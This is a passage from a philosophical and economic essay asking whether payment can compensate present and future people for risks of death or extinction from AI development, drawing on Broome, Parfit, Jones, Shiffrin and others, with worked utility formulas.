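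The argument leaves payment some role. When a state takes land for a road, most people think the taking is unjust unless the owners are paid, however useful the road is. The hiker, by contrast, may break in even if he can't pay. So payment may be necessary when the reason for an act is ordinary public benefit, but not when a life is at stake. It doesn't seem to be sufficient in either case.

Suppose the hiker could survive only by throwing the cabin's owner out into the snow. His need would be just as great, but he may not do it, however much he promises to pay the owner's family. He may, however, light a signal fire that has a one-in-a-million chance of spreading to an occupied cabin nearby, and he would owe the people inside compensation if the fire reached them. The lower probability makes the act much easier to justify, but the compensation does not justify it.

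For AI, much depends on whether developers are more like the hiker in the storm or the man on holiday. A developer who expects AI to avert a worse catastrophe is claiming to be like the hiker, and may be right. One who mainly expects to get rich is more like the man on holiday. The argument that a less responsible company would otherwise build the same system is harder to classify, because the companies together create the emergency that each uses to justify its own conduct.

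### Being better off and still wronged

Defenders of payment could stop claiming that money justifies the act and argue instead that nobody has a complaint about something that leaves him better off overall. The philosopher James Woodward answered this in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986) with the example of an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved the man's life, but the airline still violated his rights. *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* (2015) makes the related argument that a person who disregards someone's claim on him wrongs that person even when this is only a predictable side effect of what he wanted.

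The analogy with AI is imperfect because the airline didn't know that the plane would crash. If it had known and had turned the man away for that reason, he would have thanked it. AI developers do foresee large benefits, and some sincerely want future people to have them. Critics of Woodward also reply that a person who is glad of the result would waive his right afterwards. This reply is much stronger when the risk is low. At thirty, Mira might well say that the money was worth a tiny risk. If she is certain to be killed at twenty, she may enjoy the money at fifteen and still refuse to give up her right not to be killed.

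Woodward's point doesn't get weaker as the probability falls, but it depends on the person having had a right. The airline passenger clearly did. It is much less clear that Mira has a right against a one-in-a-million risk, since ordinary traffic would constantly violate such a right. So in her case, his argument shows only that money wouldn't cancel the right if she had one.

Davidson (2008), in *Wrongful Harm to Future Generations*, uses a case about two farmers to discuss unintended benefits. Alfred's leaky well irrigates his neighbour Benjamin's land for free, while smoke from Alfred's burning waste damages Benjamin's crops. Suppose the water is worth £5,000 a year to Benjamin, the smoke costs him £1,000, and Alfred could stop the smoke for £200. Benjamin is £4,000 better off for having Alfred next door. Davidson says Benjamin may still require Alfred to reduce the smoke, because they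 never bargained over the water and Alfred can't set an unbargained benefit against a harm.

If Alfred could threaten to fix the leak, Benjamin would probably pay for cleaner air. The present generation can't make a similar threat. Davidson points out that it is hard to imagine a society leaving nothing to its successors without lowering its own standard of living, because roads and scientific knowledge outlast the people who made them for their own use. Future people also can't send wealth back to pay for precautions.

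This seems a good answer to anyone who says that AI will make future people so rich that nobody owes them anything for the danger. But Alfred could stop the smoke without stopping the water. If the only pump that could irrigate the land also gave off smoke, Benjamin's complaint would be much weaker. Some of the danger from AI may be inseparable from its benefits, but some isn't. A company that skips a safety test to release a product a month earlier is like Alfred refusing to spend the £200.

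Davidson's argument also doesn't apply to deliberate payments by Alfred. If he left £1,000 on Benjamin's doorstep for the ruined crops, Benjamin would have recovered his loss, though he might still object that Alfred never asked him. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a bequest made specifically to compensate future people, but such a bequest might not make up for a death.

Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher and legal scholar, invented a case in which the benefit is deliberate. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), a rich man wants to share his fortune with the people of a nearby island but cannot communicate with them. He flies over and drops cubes of gold, taking care not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and admits that he is better off overall, but he isn't sure that he would have agreed to the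 risk if asked.

Shiffrin's explanation is that preventing a greater harm can justify harming someone without consent, while giving him a pure benefit can't. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to pull him out of the water, but not to make him rich. If she is right, the reason for building a dangerous AI system matters more than the size of its benefits. Curing diseases that would otherwise kill people might help to justify some risk to them. Making comfortable people more comfortable wouldn't, and neither would leaving them extra wealth, which is a pure benefit like the gold cubes in Shiffrin's example.

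When death is certain, Shiffrin's view gives the expected answer, since the company kills Mira and prevents nothing worse from happening to her. The view has trouble with small risks. Parents drive their children to the beach, which gives the children a pure benefit at a small risk of death, and a four-year-old's agreement hardly counts as consent. Few people think this is wrong. One could answer that parents have a special authority over their children, which an AI company doesn't have over anyone's children. But it also seems permissible to hold a public firework display that carries a one-in-a-billion risk of death to a baby asleep nearby. Shiffrin's distinction looks right for serious harms but probably doesn't hold for very small risks.

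The distinction between removing a harm and providing a benefit is also unclear. Someone born into poverty may count relief from it as the removal of a harm, while an economist may record the same money as a gain. An AI developer would have a strong incentive to describe its products as removing harms.

### Replacing what a person lost

In *Theories of Compensation* (1989), the political theorist Robert Goodin distinguished compensation that lets people go on pursuing the same ends from compensation that offers them different ends instead. An artificial leg helps a man who has lost a leg to go on walking. A cruise doesn't help a widow do anything she used to do with her husband, even if it leaves her as happy as she was before he died. Goodin thought the second kind of compensation was inferior, and that people shouldn't treat a harm as acceptable merely because they could compensate for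 it in this way.

Death ends all of a person's projects at once, so nothing can replace the means to them. Any payment for a certain death is therefore like the cruise at best. If the company's money buys Mira ten marvellous years, it gives her something different from the sixty years she would otherwise have lived, and doesn't restore them. This helps explain Nozick's remark about injuries that no payment could compensate for. A large enough sum might make a short life happier in total than a longer one, but Goodin's distinction shows why that wouldn't settle whether the money compensates for the death.

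The case for compensation looks better when the chance of death is one in a million. Mira's only certain loss is a little safety, and money can buy safety. If her family spends part of the payment on a smoke alarm that lowers her chance of dying by one in a million, she is as safe as she would have been without the machine, so the alarm works like the artificial leg. But the alarm must protect Mira herself, and she must face other dangers large enough to reduce. Both conditions are hard to meet when the risk is 4%. Most young people in rich countries have much less than a 4% chance of dying from all other dangers over a decade, so no smoke alarm could make up the difference.

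### Safety, wealth and injuries that nobody can repair

The philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Bequeathing Hazards* (1999) that two kinds of rights are at stake when people pass dangers on to the future. Property rights protect what people own, and money can usually make up for damage to it. Security rights protect people's bodies, and Shue denied that extra wealth could justify violating them. For example, making someone rich would not justify then assaulting them.

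Davidson criticizes a related practice in economics, the discounting of future harm. At a typical discount rate of 4% a year, a dollar spent today counts as much as fifty dollars of climate damage a century from now, partly because economists expect future people to be richer. He points out that no court would accept this reasoning between people alive today. For example, the Mexican government couldn't excuse air pollution that harms Americans on the grounds that Americans are richer and live far away.

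The obvious objection to Shue is that people often trade safety for money, as when they take dangerous jobs for higher pay or buy cheaper cars with fewer airbags. Shue's defenders can answer that these people make the trade for themselves, whereas nobody asked Mira. This is a good answer, but governments also make such trades for their citizens. A council that builds a school with money that could have paid for crash barriers accepts a few more road deaths in return for the school. When the risks are small and widely shared, this seems to be a normal part of running a town, and the citizens can at least vote the council out.

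So the rule that wealth can't make up for lost security is convincing when the harm is certain but too strict when the risk is low, at least if it forbids every trade. In *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution* (2003), which is about accident law, the American legal scholar Gregory Keating offers the most practical answer to where the rule starts to apply.

Ordinary negligence law is often explained in terms of costs and benefits. Davidson uses a similar test, saying that future people can demand protection only from unreasonable risk, meaning risk that exceeds the cost of precautions. Keating accepts this kind of test for damage that money can repair, such as a dented car, but thinks that death and crippling injury call for more care than the test requires. American safety regulation often requires firms to reduce significant risks of such harm as far as they can without ruining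 the activity.

Suppose a guard on a machine costs £50,000 and removes a 1% chance that a worker will be killed. If a regulator values a life at £2 million, the guard prevents an expected loss of £20,000, so it fails the cost-benefit test. Under the stricter standard, the firm must fit the guard if it can do so and stay in business. Paying the worker's family is not a substitute for the guard, because it doesn't compensate the worker.

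Unlike Shue's rule, Keating's standard covers only significant risks. The leading opinion in a 1980 US Supreme Court case about benzene in workplaces gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. Mira's one-in-a-million risk is halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, so the examples don't settle whether it is significant. A 4% chance of death is forty times the one-in-a-thousand risk.

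If AI carries anything like that risk, this standard requires developers to take every feasible precaution first, and uses compensation only for the danger that remains. But it would still allow a very dangerous activity if no feasible precaution could make it safe. That may be tolerable for workers in one factory, because they can look for other jobs. Future people can't leave, so a standard that let an industry endanger all of them because it had done its best would be too weak.

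### Regret and permission

In many of these examples, somebody still owes something afterwards. The hiker should leave a note as well as money, and the rich man should certainly apologise for the broken arm. Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for what a person still owes after doing the best thing available. Some people think a moral remainder shows that the act was wrong, on the grounds that nobody needs to apologise for behaving properly.

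That inference is mistaken. A woman who misses a friend's wedding because she stopped to drive an injured stranger to hospital owes her friend an explanation, but she would be right to stop again. Whether an act was impermissible depends on whether the person should have done something else, given what he knew at the time. When the hiker apologizes, he and the window's owner can both agree that he should have broken it. The man who came for a free holiday also owes an apology, and his must include saying that he won't do it again.

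Owing a debt to future people wouldn't settle whether building AI was wrong, and neither would paying it. When the risk of death is low, there is usually no moral debt unless the harm happens. A driver, for example, doesn't apologise to every pedestrian he safely passes. When a death is certain, the company knows before it starts exactly what it will owe and that it can never repay it, and no ordinary benefit could make going ahead merely regrettable rather than wrong.

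Extinction raises a further problem, because it would leave no one to receive the apology or the money. This doesn't by itself make a risk of extinction impermissible, since a penniless hiker may break in to save his life even if he knows that he will never repay the owner. But he owes only for a chair and some tinned food. Risking everybody's life would require a far stronger reason than the prospect of greater wealth, and the risk would have to be far smaller than 4%. These philosophers are much clearer about why payment fails for the gravest risks than about how small a risk must be before payment works.

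### A Swiss survey about nuclear waste

There is some evidence about how people react to offers of payment for risk. In 1970 the British social scientist Richard Titmuss claimed that paying blood donors weakens their sense of civic duty. Economists such as Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow assumed instead that payment adds to people's existing generosity, so a higher price would bring in more blood. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee tested these competing views in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), on a subject closer to that of this report.

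Researchers asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, first without compensation and then with it. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post that summarises the results, 50.8% of 305 residents accepted the site without payment and only 24.6% accepted it with payment. In another survey, of 206 residents, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. Offers went as high as $8,700 per person, and the amount made no difference.

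On the usual interpretation, people who saw the site as their share of a national burden stopped seeing it that way once they were offered money. Neuteleers (2017) discusses the survey alongside a study of child care centres in Haifa, where parents collected their children later after the centres introduced a fine for lateness. But he also cites a 2015 review that found the evidence on this effect in environmental policy inconclusive, partly because researchers use their terms inconsistently. The Swiss results are striking, but they come from answers about a hypothetical payment.

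Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked these residents whether they would agree to the site, so the answers don't show that payment can't cancel the wrong of a risk. A resident who said no to the paid offer was refusing consent, which doesn't tell us whether payment could make the site fair to someone who had no chance to refuse. And half of the first group were willing to take the risk for nothing, so they can't have thought that exposure to it was a wrong that needed cancelling.

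People's attitudes can also be mistaken. The site might wrong the family living next to it even if 90% of the village welcomed the money, and an offer that 90% found insulting might still be better than leaving them exposed and unpaid. A poll is good evidence of what people will put up with and what makes them feel bribed. A moral conclusion also requires an argument that the feeling is reasonable, which takes the same arguments about rights and consent as before.

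The effect on the people who pay may matter more here than the effect on those who receive. Future people won't be deciding whether to volunteer for a burden, so payment can't make them less willing. But the Haifa parents seem to have treated the fine as a fee that entitled them to be late. A company or government that set up a fund for future people might likewise come to see it as the price of a risk it would otherwise have hesitated to take.

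## How much it would take to compensate for a risk of death

A fund that compensated future people for their exposure would need to know how much to pay them. Economists already estimate the monetary value of small risks of death, and governments use these estimates to decide whether a safer road junction is worth the money. But a 4% chance of extinction is hundreds of times larger than the risks behind those estimates, and the compensation required doesn't rise in proportion to the risk.

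### The price of a small risk

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Rethinking the Value of Life* explains that economists usually estimate how much money people require to accept a risk of death from wages, and sometimes from surveys. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more. If 10,000 people take the dangerous job, together they receive an extra $10 million, and on average one of them dies from the added risk. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life. It means that each worker accepted a very small risk for $1,000, not that anyone would accept certain death for $10 million.

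A person's willingness to accept a risk is the least compensation they would take to bear it, and their willingness to pay is the most they would give to be rid of it. If future people are entitled to a world without the risk, willingness to accept is the right measure for them. It can be much larger than willingness to pay, because people cannot pay more than they own but can demand any amount.

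Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American who might live another 40 years. That comes to $250,000 for each year of life, or about six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000.

The compensation people would require for a risk of death can't stay proportional to the risk all the way from tiny risks to certain death. If it did, a 4% chance of death would require $400,000 and certain death $10 million, but hardly anyone would accept $10 million to die today.

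The payment needed to compensate someone for a risk of death has to rise faster than the risk. In *How to value a person's life*, the British philosopher and economist John Broome (2022) explains that money is worth less to someone who probably won't live to spend it, so each dollar does them less good on average as the risk rises. He compares measuring the badness of a risk in money to using a measuring rod that keeps changing length. Broome thinks the badness itself is proportional to the probability, so that a 10% chance of death is exactly a tenth as bad as death.

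### Fair payment before the outcome

A simple formula shows how quickly the price rises. Let c be what a person would consume each year without the risk, c′ what he consumes with the payment, and p the chance of death. Let u(c) measure how good his life is at a given level of consumption, with death counting as 0. If the danger strikes before he spends any of the money, the payment is fair ex ante when his prospects with the risk and the money are as good as they would have been with neither:

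(1 − p) × u(c′) = u(c)

The left side is the chance that he survives multiplied by the value of the richer life he would then have. The chance that he dies adds p × 0 = 0. Dividing by 1 − p gives u(c′) = u(c) / (1 − p), so compensating for a 10% risk requires a life one-ninth better if he survives.

How much money it takes to make a life one-ninth better depends on the shape of u. Set c = 1 for the person's consumption without the risk, and compare two shapes that Jones uses:

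- **A ceiling on the value of wealth:** u = 7 − 1/c. Doubling consumption from 1 to 2 adds 0.5, the next doubling adds 0.25, and no amount of money ever brings u up to 7.
- **No ceiling:** u = 6 + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling adds about 0.7, however rich the person already is.

Jones chose the 7 and the 6 so that in both cases a year of life is worth six years' consumption, in line with the evidence from wages. For a 5% risk, the ceiling formula requires u(c′) = 6 / 0.95 = 6.316. So 1/c′ = 7 − 6.316 = 0.684 and c′ = 1.46, which means the person needs 46% higher consumption in every remaining year of his life.

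The table gives the consumption a person would need, as a multiple of what he would have had without the risk.

| Chance of death | Small-risk price simply multiplied | With a ceiling | Without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 4% | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 5% | 1.30 | 1.46 | 1.37 |
| 10% | 1.60 | 3.00 | 1.95 |
| 14% | 1.84 | 43 | 2.66 |
| 20% | 2.20 | no sum is enough | 4.48 |
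| 50% | 4.00 | no sum is enough | 403 |

At a 1% risk, the three methods give the same answer to the nearest percentage point. Workers accept risks far smaller than 1%, so we can't use wages to determine which formula is right. At a 4% risk, which is the chance of extinction in the hundred futures, someone who consumes $40,000 a year would need about $13,000 more each year with a ceiling and $11,000 more without one.

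Above that, the two formulas soon diverge. With a ceiling, the formula simplifies to c′ = (1 − p) / (1 − 7p), so a 10% risk requires three times the consumption and a 14% risk requires 43 times. The denominator reaches zero when p is one-seventh, or about 14.3%. At that risk or higher, a person would need a life worth 7 or more to make up for the risk, and no amount of money can provide one.

Broome's point about not living to spend the money explains only a small part of this. If every extra dollar did a survivor as much good as the last, compensating for a 10% risk would take 67% more consumption instead of 60%. The rest of the rise, from 67% to 200%, comes from extra money doing people less good the more they already have.

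If utility from consumption has no ceiling, some finite payment can always compensate for a risk of death. This is little help when the risk is high, since a 50% risk would require 403 times the consumption and a 90% risk would require more wealth than any economy could supply.

### Whether the value of wealth has a ceiling

Economists describe the shape of such formulas with a number called risk aversion. It is 1 for the formula without a ceiling and 2 for the one with a ceiling, and any value above 1 produces a ceiling. Growiec and Prettner assume a value above 1 because most estimates of individuals' risk aversion are above 1. Those estimates come from people choosing among fairly ordinary incomes, so they are weak evidence about what someone would gain from 43 times their present consumption.

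Jones prefers a ceiling for a different reason. Without one, a planner offered infinite wealth would accept any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing. This seems a good reason, since it is hard to believe that any amount of wealth could justify a 99% chance of killing everyone. It also seems realistic that someone with $1.7 million a year to spend (43 times $40,000) would want little more that money can buy.

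He may still want more years to live. Jones notes that the ceiling doesn't apply to extra life, because extra life is "in the same units" as the risk of death. By the same arithmetic, an 11% longer life makes up for a 10% risk of dying at the start, so someone who would have lived to 80 needs to live to about 89.

The largest risk of death that money can make up for is lower for people who would have been rich anyway. Jones points out that poor people should be more willing than rich people to risk their lives for higher living standards, because they have more to gain. In his formula, the ceiling is 1/(7c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. If consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, people in sixty years will have about 3.3 times what people have now, and the largest compensable risk for them is about 4.4%. Compensating them for a 4% risk would take nearly twelve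 times the consumption they would otherwise have had. Economists use the expected wealth of future people to justify discounting, but that wealth also makes them harder to compensate for a risk of death.

The payment can be smaller if the person receives it well before the danger. The formula assumes that the danger strikes before he spends anything. If he has the extra money from birth and the danger comes halfway through his life, only half of his life is at stake, so a 10% risk requires the same payment as a 5% risk at the start. With a ceiling, he would need 46% more consumption instead of three times as much.

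### Broome's sealed box

All of these sums are prices for a person's risk of death. Broome (1978) argued in *Trying to Value a Life* that this risk is the wrong thing to price, because the price exists only while nobody knows who will die.

Broome started from a version of the Kaldor-Hicks test in which the winners actually pay the losers. He noticed that any project that causes a death fails this test, even one that spares millions of people great suffering. Mira's machine fails it when her death is certain. The economist E. J. Mishan had avoided the problem by pricing the risk each person runs instead of the death itself.

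Broome imagines a government that plans to close the only treatment centre for a rare disease, which is fatal without treatment. A government laboratory is still running the tests that will show who has it. Today everyone has a small chance of being ill and would accept a small payment, so the closure passes the compensation test. Tomorrow the names will be known, and the same closure will fail because no sum will satisfy the people on the list. In another version, a computer has already put the names in a sealed box that nobody has opened. In a third, the government has seen the names but hasn't told the people on the list, so it can still compensate them with small payments.

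Mishan's method also ranks a project that will kill a thousand unknown people above one that will kill a single known person. And if people ignore risks as small as one in ten million, a country of fifty million could kill five of its people at random and count the cost as zero.

Broome concluded that the method takes unfair advantage of people's ignorance. The government doesn't know who will die either, but it knows that somebody will, and that no sum would compensate that person. He would trust only an ex post valuation, and he called the ex ante valuation of a death "worthless".

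Broome didn't conclude that every project that kills someone is wrong. If economists measured losses in roses, no number of roses would make up for a serious injury, but it wouldn't follow that the injury was infinitely bad. Roses would just be a poor measure of it. Broome thinks money is a better measure than roses but still can't measure a death.

Economists answered quickly, among them Jones-Lee (1979) in *Trying to value a life: Why Broome does not sweep clean*. Mishan's defence was that each person is the best judge of his own interest, so economists should accept the price he names even if he has misjudged the risk. Broome replied that even someone who knows his exact chance of dying doesn't know whether he will die, which he would need to know to name an adequate price.

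Perhaps the best defence of Mishan is that it isn't unfair to use ignorance that everyone shares. A hospital that performs a thousand operations, each with a 1% risk of death, can be nearly certain that some of its patients will die, but it doesn't trick them if it tells them all the odds and they agree. The government in Broome's story tricks people because it has read the names, whereas a laboratory that hasn't finished its tests isn't hiding anything. One could even say that Broome's argument would make the hospital's consent forms worthless too.

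I think this defence succeeds for the patients, but their operations are fair because they agreed to them. Nobody paid them for the risk. Accepting a price for a risk to yourself is also a form of agreement, and that agreement remains even if Broome's objection rules out the money as compensation. People who haven't been born have agreed to nothing, so the payment alone would have to make the risk fair to them, and Broome is right that it does nothing for someone who dies before he can use it.

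A later paper, *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Hammitt and Treich, 2007), gives partial support to both sides. It finds that information about who faces more risk doesn't change people's total expected well-being but does change the total payment they would require. The ceiling formula shows how large the change can be. If exactly one person in a group of 1,000 will die, the extra payments add up to about six times one person's consumption. If it becomes known that the victim is one of ten people, the total for those ten is 20 times one person's consumption. If he is one of seven, no sum is enough. One person dies in every case, so the payments can't be measuring how bad the death is. Broome found the same fault, but it lies in adding up payments and doesn't show that it is wrong to judge a risk before the outcome is known.

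Broome's argument also fits extinction less well than it fits the treatment centre, where the government knows that somebody will die. Extinction kills everyone alive at the time in 4 of the hundred futures and nobody in the other 96, so there are no particular victims to identify. Nobody can say in advance that the payment is certain to leave a victim uncompensated, though it would leave everyone uncompensated in those 4 futures. A survivable disaster is closer to his example, because some people would die and others would live.

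### How much risk a planner would accept

Two papers on the economics of AI, one by Jones and one by Growiec and Prettner, calculate how large a risk of extinction a given gain from AI would be worth, rather than how large a payment would compensate for a given risk. In both papers, a planner maximizes the expected total of everyone's well-being.

In Jones's simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% for every year that the planner lets it run, and each year brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. A year of life is initially worth six years' consumption, so the risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable, and he stops when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. Without a ceiling on the value of wealth, this takes forty years, by which time consumption is 55 times higher and he has accepted a one-in-three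 chance of extinction. With a ceiling, he stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption from the start, so he never turns the AI on. Jones says that these yearly risks are made up.

In his other version, people face a single danger when they adopt AI, and if they survive it, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. The planner accepts a risk of up to 35% when the value of wealth has almost no ceiling, 4.9% at a risk aversion of 2, and 1.9% at a risk aversion of 3. By this measure, the 4% chance of extinction in the hundred futures would be barely worth taking at a risk aversion of 2, if we ignore the six survivable disasters.

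Making AI more productive barely changes this. Even if it brought infinite wealth at once, the planner with a risk aversion of 2 would accept a risk of no more than 7.1%. This is half of the one-seventh limit in the payment formula, because Jones takes into account that people would also have grown richer without AI. Longer lives make a much bigger difference. If AI halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the planner would accept a 29% risk in return for 10% growth.

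Growiec and Prettner's planner is far more cautious. They assume that AI raises growth to 30% a year, that the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and that risk aversion is 1.5. The planner then accepts a risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%. If the AI is certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner builds it only if people would have at least 196 years first. Setting risk aversion to 1 removes the ceiling on utility and raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction to 45%.

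The 0.28% figure, which seems to support a strict limit, depends on an assumption that is hard to defend. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, that level is one dollar a year. People in the model are therefore already within half a percent of the ceiling, so more wealth would do almost nothing for them. They also value a year of life at about 430 years' consumption, some seventy times Jones's figure. Workers with these preferences would want around $70,000 to take the 1-in-10,000 risk that workers in the earlier example took for $1,000.

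Jones's range of about 2% to 5% better reflects what real behaviour implies, if wealth is the only benefit and has a ceiling. It is still a guess, because it extrapolates from preferences about tiny risks to a danger nobody has ever been paid to accept.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate, assuming no ceiling, how much the planner would give up to make AI safe. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of everyone's consumption every year for ever. When consumption grows by 30% a year, it recovers from a cut of that size in about seven years, so the cut delays growth by about seven years. But people alive in those first years would have to live on an eighth of what they have now, for the sake of later people who would hardly notice the difference. How much a society should spend on safety is a separate question.

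### Who bears the risk, and whether they agreed

A planner who adds up everyone's welfare can miss this kind of unfairness. In Jones's version with a single danger, everyone alive when AI arrives faces the whole risk, while people born later enjoy the richer economy without having faced it. In the planner's total, the later gains can outweigh a net loss to the people who were exposed. Someone with a year left to live would get only a little extra consumption from the faster growth. At a risk aversion of 2, he should accept a risk of little more than 1% for his own sake, but the planner accepts 4.9% on his behalf.

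In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones acknowledges that this could justify a lower limit on acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner add that people may accept more danger to themselves than to humanity as a whole because their families can outlive them.

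Broome keeps fairness separate from the total amount of good. He agrees with the economist Peter Diamond that it is fairer to spread a risk widely than to concentrate it on one person, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. In 1982 Britain's National Radiological Protection Board preferred radiation deaths spread across the country to the same number of deaths among people living near a nuclear plant. Broome thinks this may have been the fair choice, but that the board was wrong to base it on the fact that the required payments add up to less when the risk is spread out. A risk of extinction is spread across everyone alive at the time, but the gains from AI needn't be spread that widely.

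Adding up payments is also unfair to the poor. People in poor countries would pay less to avoid a danger because they need the money for other things, so a calculation based on willingness to pay gives priority to saving lives in rich countries. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, Broome objects that the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of the damage from carbon emissions values lives in this way and makes no adjustment for people's wealth. If a fund for future people set its payments by what each person would demand, it would give the poorest the least. Adding up payments can also produce inconsistent rankings. Broome cites the economist Tibor Scitovsky, who showed in 1941 that this method can rank a change as an improvement and then, once the change has happened, rank undoing it as an improvement too.

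Some people would refuse any amount of money for a risk they hadn't agreed to, because they think others have no right to endanger them. Those who would accept money would need different amounts. At a 4% risk, someone with a risk aversion of 1 needs 28% more consumption, someone at 2 needs 33% more, and someone at 3 needs 41% more, so a fund could satisfy all three by raising everyone's consumption by 41%. At a 10% risk, the first two need 95% and 200% more, but no payment is enough for the third, because money can't compensate someone with a risk aversion of 3 for a risk of one in thirteen or more.

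Living people can at least say how cautious they are. Aaronson calls the largest chance of extinction that someone would accept for the sake of AI their "Faust parameter", and he regards it as a matter of individual judgement. Häggström doesn't give a figure for his own, but says it is well below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system.

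The compensation developers would accept for a risk of death may be a poor guide to what other people would accept. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will decide whether to take the gamble, and think their careers suggest they are unusually willing to take this kind of risk. If these people also set the compensation, they would probably choose an amount they would accept themselves. At a 10% risk, an amount that just satisfied someone with a risk aversion of 1 would not fully compensate anyone more risk-averse, and people who haven't been born can't object that it is too low.

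## People whose existence depends on the choice, and people who never exist

Each payment worked out so far depends on the difference between the life a person leads with the risk and the life that person would have led without it. Full compensation makes up that difference. This works for Mira, the girl endangered by the machine, because she would have been born whether or not the company built it. It doesn't work for most future people. Some will exist only because people developed AI, so they have no alternative life to compare with their own. If a catastrophe ends humanity, others will never exist, and nobody can pay them anything.

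### The Risky Policy

Derek Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, argued that a person's existence depends on when his parents conceived him. If they had waited a month, they would have had a different child instead. Public choices affect when couples conceive and even who meets whom. Parfit asked how many of his readers could say they would have been born if nobody had invented railways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births.

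An AI system used by hundreds of millions of people would have a similar effect, even if it only changed when they go to bed. A child conceived in the week after its launch would probably have existed without it, but almost no one born sixty years later would have.

In Parfit's Risky Policy case, a community chooses between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least three centuries. It picks the one that makes people somewhat richer over the next century but involves burying nuclear waste. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation, which gives thousands of people an incurable disease. The disease affects only people born after the leak and has no symptoms until it kills them at about forty, but their lives are still worth living.

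Most people think the community acted wrongly, but it is hard to find anyone for whom its choice was worse. This is called the non-identity problem. The choice wasn't worse even for those who died at forty, because under the safe policy they would never have existed, and other people would have lived in their place.

The non-identity problem is narrower for AI than for buried waste, because people keep making decisions about an AI system for as long as it runs, while a community has little left to decide once the waste is in the ground. Suppose a company launches a system in 2027, a girl who would not exist without the launch is born in 2030, and in 2035 the company ignores a warning and leaves the system on. The girl is already five, so the 2035 decision can make her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and the ordinary standard of compensation applies to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia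 of Philosophy describes a similar argument about historical injustice by George Sher, who holds that people who fail to repair an old wrong can commit a new one against those alive by then. The non-identity problem therefore mainly affects decisions made before a person's conception, above all the decision to develop the technology.

### The view that nobody owes these people anything

Some philosophers hold that an act harms someone only if it leaves that person worse off than he would otherwise have been. On this view, a person who would never have existed without AI and has a life worth living can't claim compensation for its development. The generation that developed AI may still leave him something, but only as a gift.

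The formula for fair payment before the outcome, (1 − p) × u(c′) = u(c), doesn't work for someone who exists only if the risk is taken, because he has no life without the risk to put on the right-hand side. One could put 0 there, as if never existing were the same as dying, but then he would need no payment however great the danger, which hardly anyone would call fair. An ordinary life has a value of 6 in the earlier examples, so even with a 99% chance of early death the left-hand side is 0.01 × 6 = 0.06, which is more than 0.

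The same reasoning undermines the bequest. According to *Possible People*, existence can be good for someone without being better for him than never existing, and a richer life would be better for him than a poorer one. But the same person could rarely have had either life, because changing the conditions that make a life better usually also changes who is born. A bequest large enough to pay for new schools and hospitals would affect who meets whom, just as AI does. By this standard, it wouldn't make people born long afterwards better off, so it couldn't compensate them even if somebody had harmed them. Money left unspent until the recipient is alive would mostly avoid this problem.

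Parfit didn't conclude that the Risky Policy was acceptable. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* (2020) quotes him asking whether people discussing social policies should pretend that such a choice is against future people's interests, although it isn't. He didn't want his argument to make anyone less concerned about the future.

Harman (2004) argues in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating* that an act can harm people without making them worse off than they would have been. The paper discusses a policy on radioactive waste that seems clearly wrong because of the harm to future people who will suffer from it. Those people would not exist without the policy, so if harming someone always meant making them worse off, nobody could object to the policy because it harms them.

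### Payment up to a threshold

On a threshold account, which is one way to define such a harm, an act harms a person if it brings him into existence with a life below a fixed level or later pushes him below it, even if he would never have existed without the act. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes an exception for an agent who can't avoid causing harm but minimizes it. An AI company could hardly use this exception if it could have avoided the harm by not building the system.

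On this account, a generation owes its successors enough to bring them up to the threshold, so the amount depends on where the threshold is. Suppose the survivors of a disaster live on £5,000 a year each. If the threshold is the cost of basic needs, say £8,000, each is due £3,000 a year. If it is the living standard of the generation that took the risk, say £30,000, each is due £25,000 a year. If it is the average among a person's own contemporaries, a disaster that makes everyone equally poor harms nobody. Basic needs seem the most defensible choice, because anyone who lacks food or shelter suffers serious damage, whatever their tastes and whenever they live. However, this choice sets the payment quite low.

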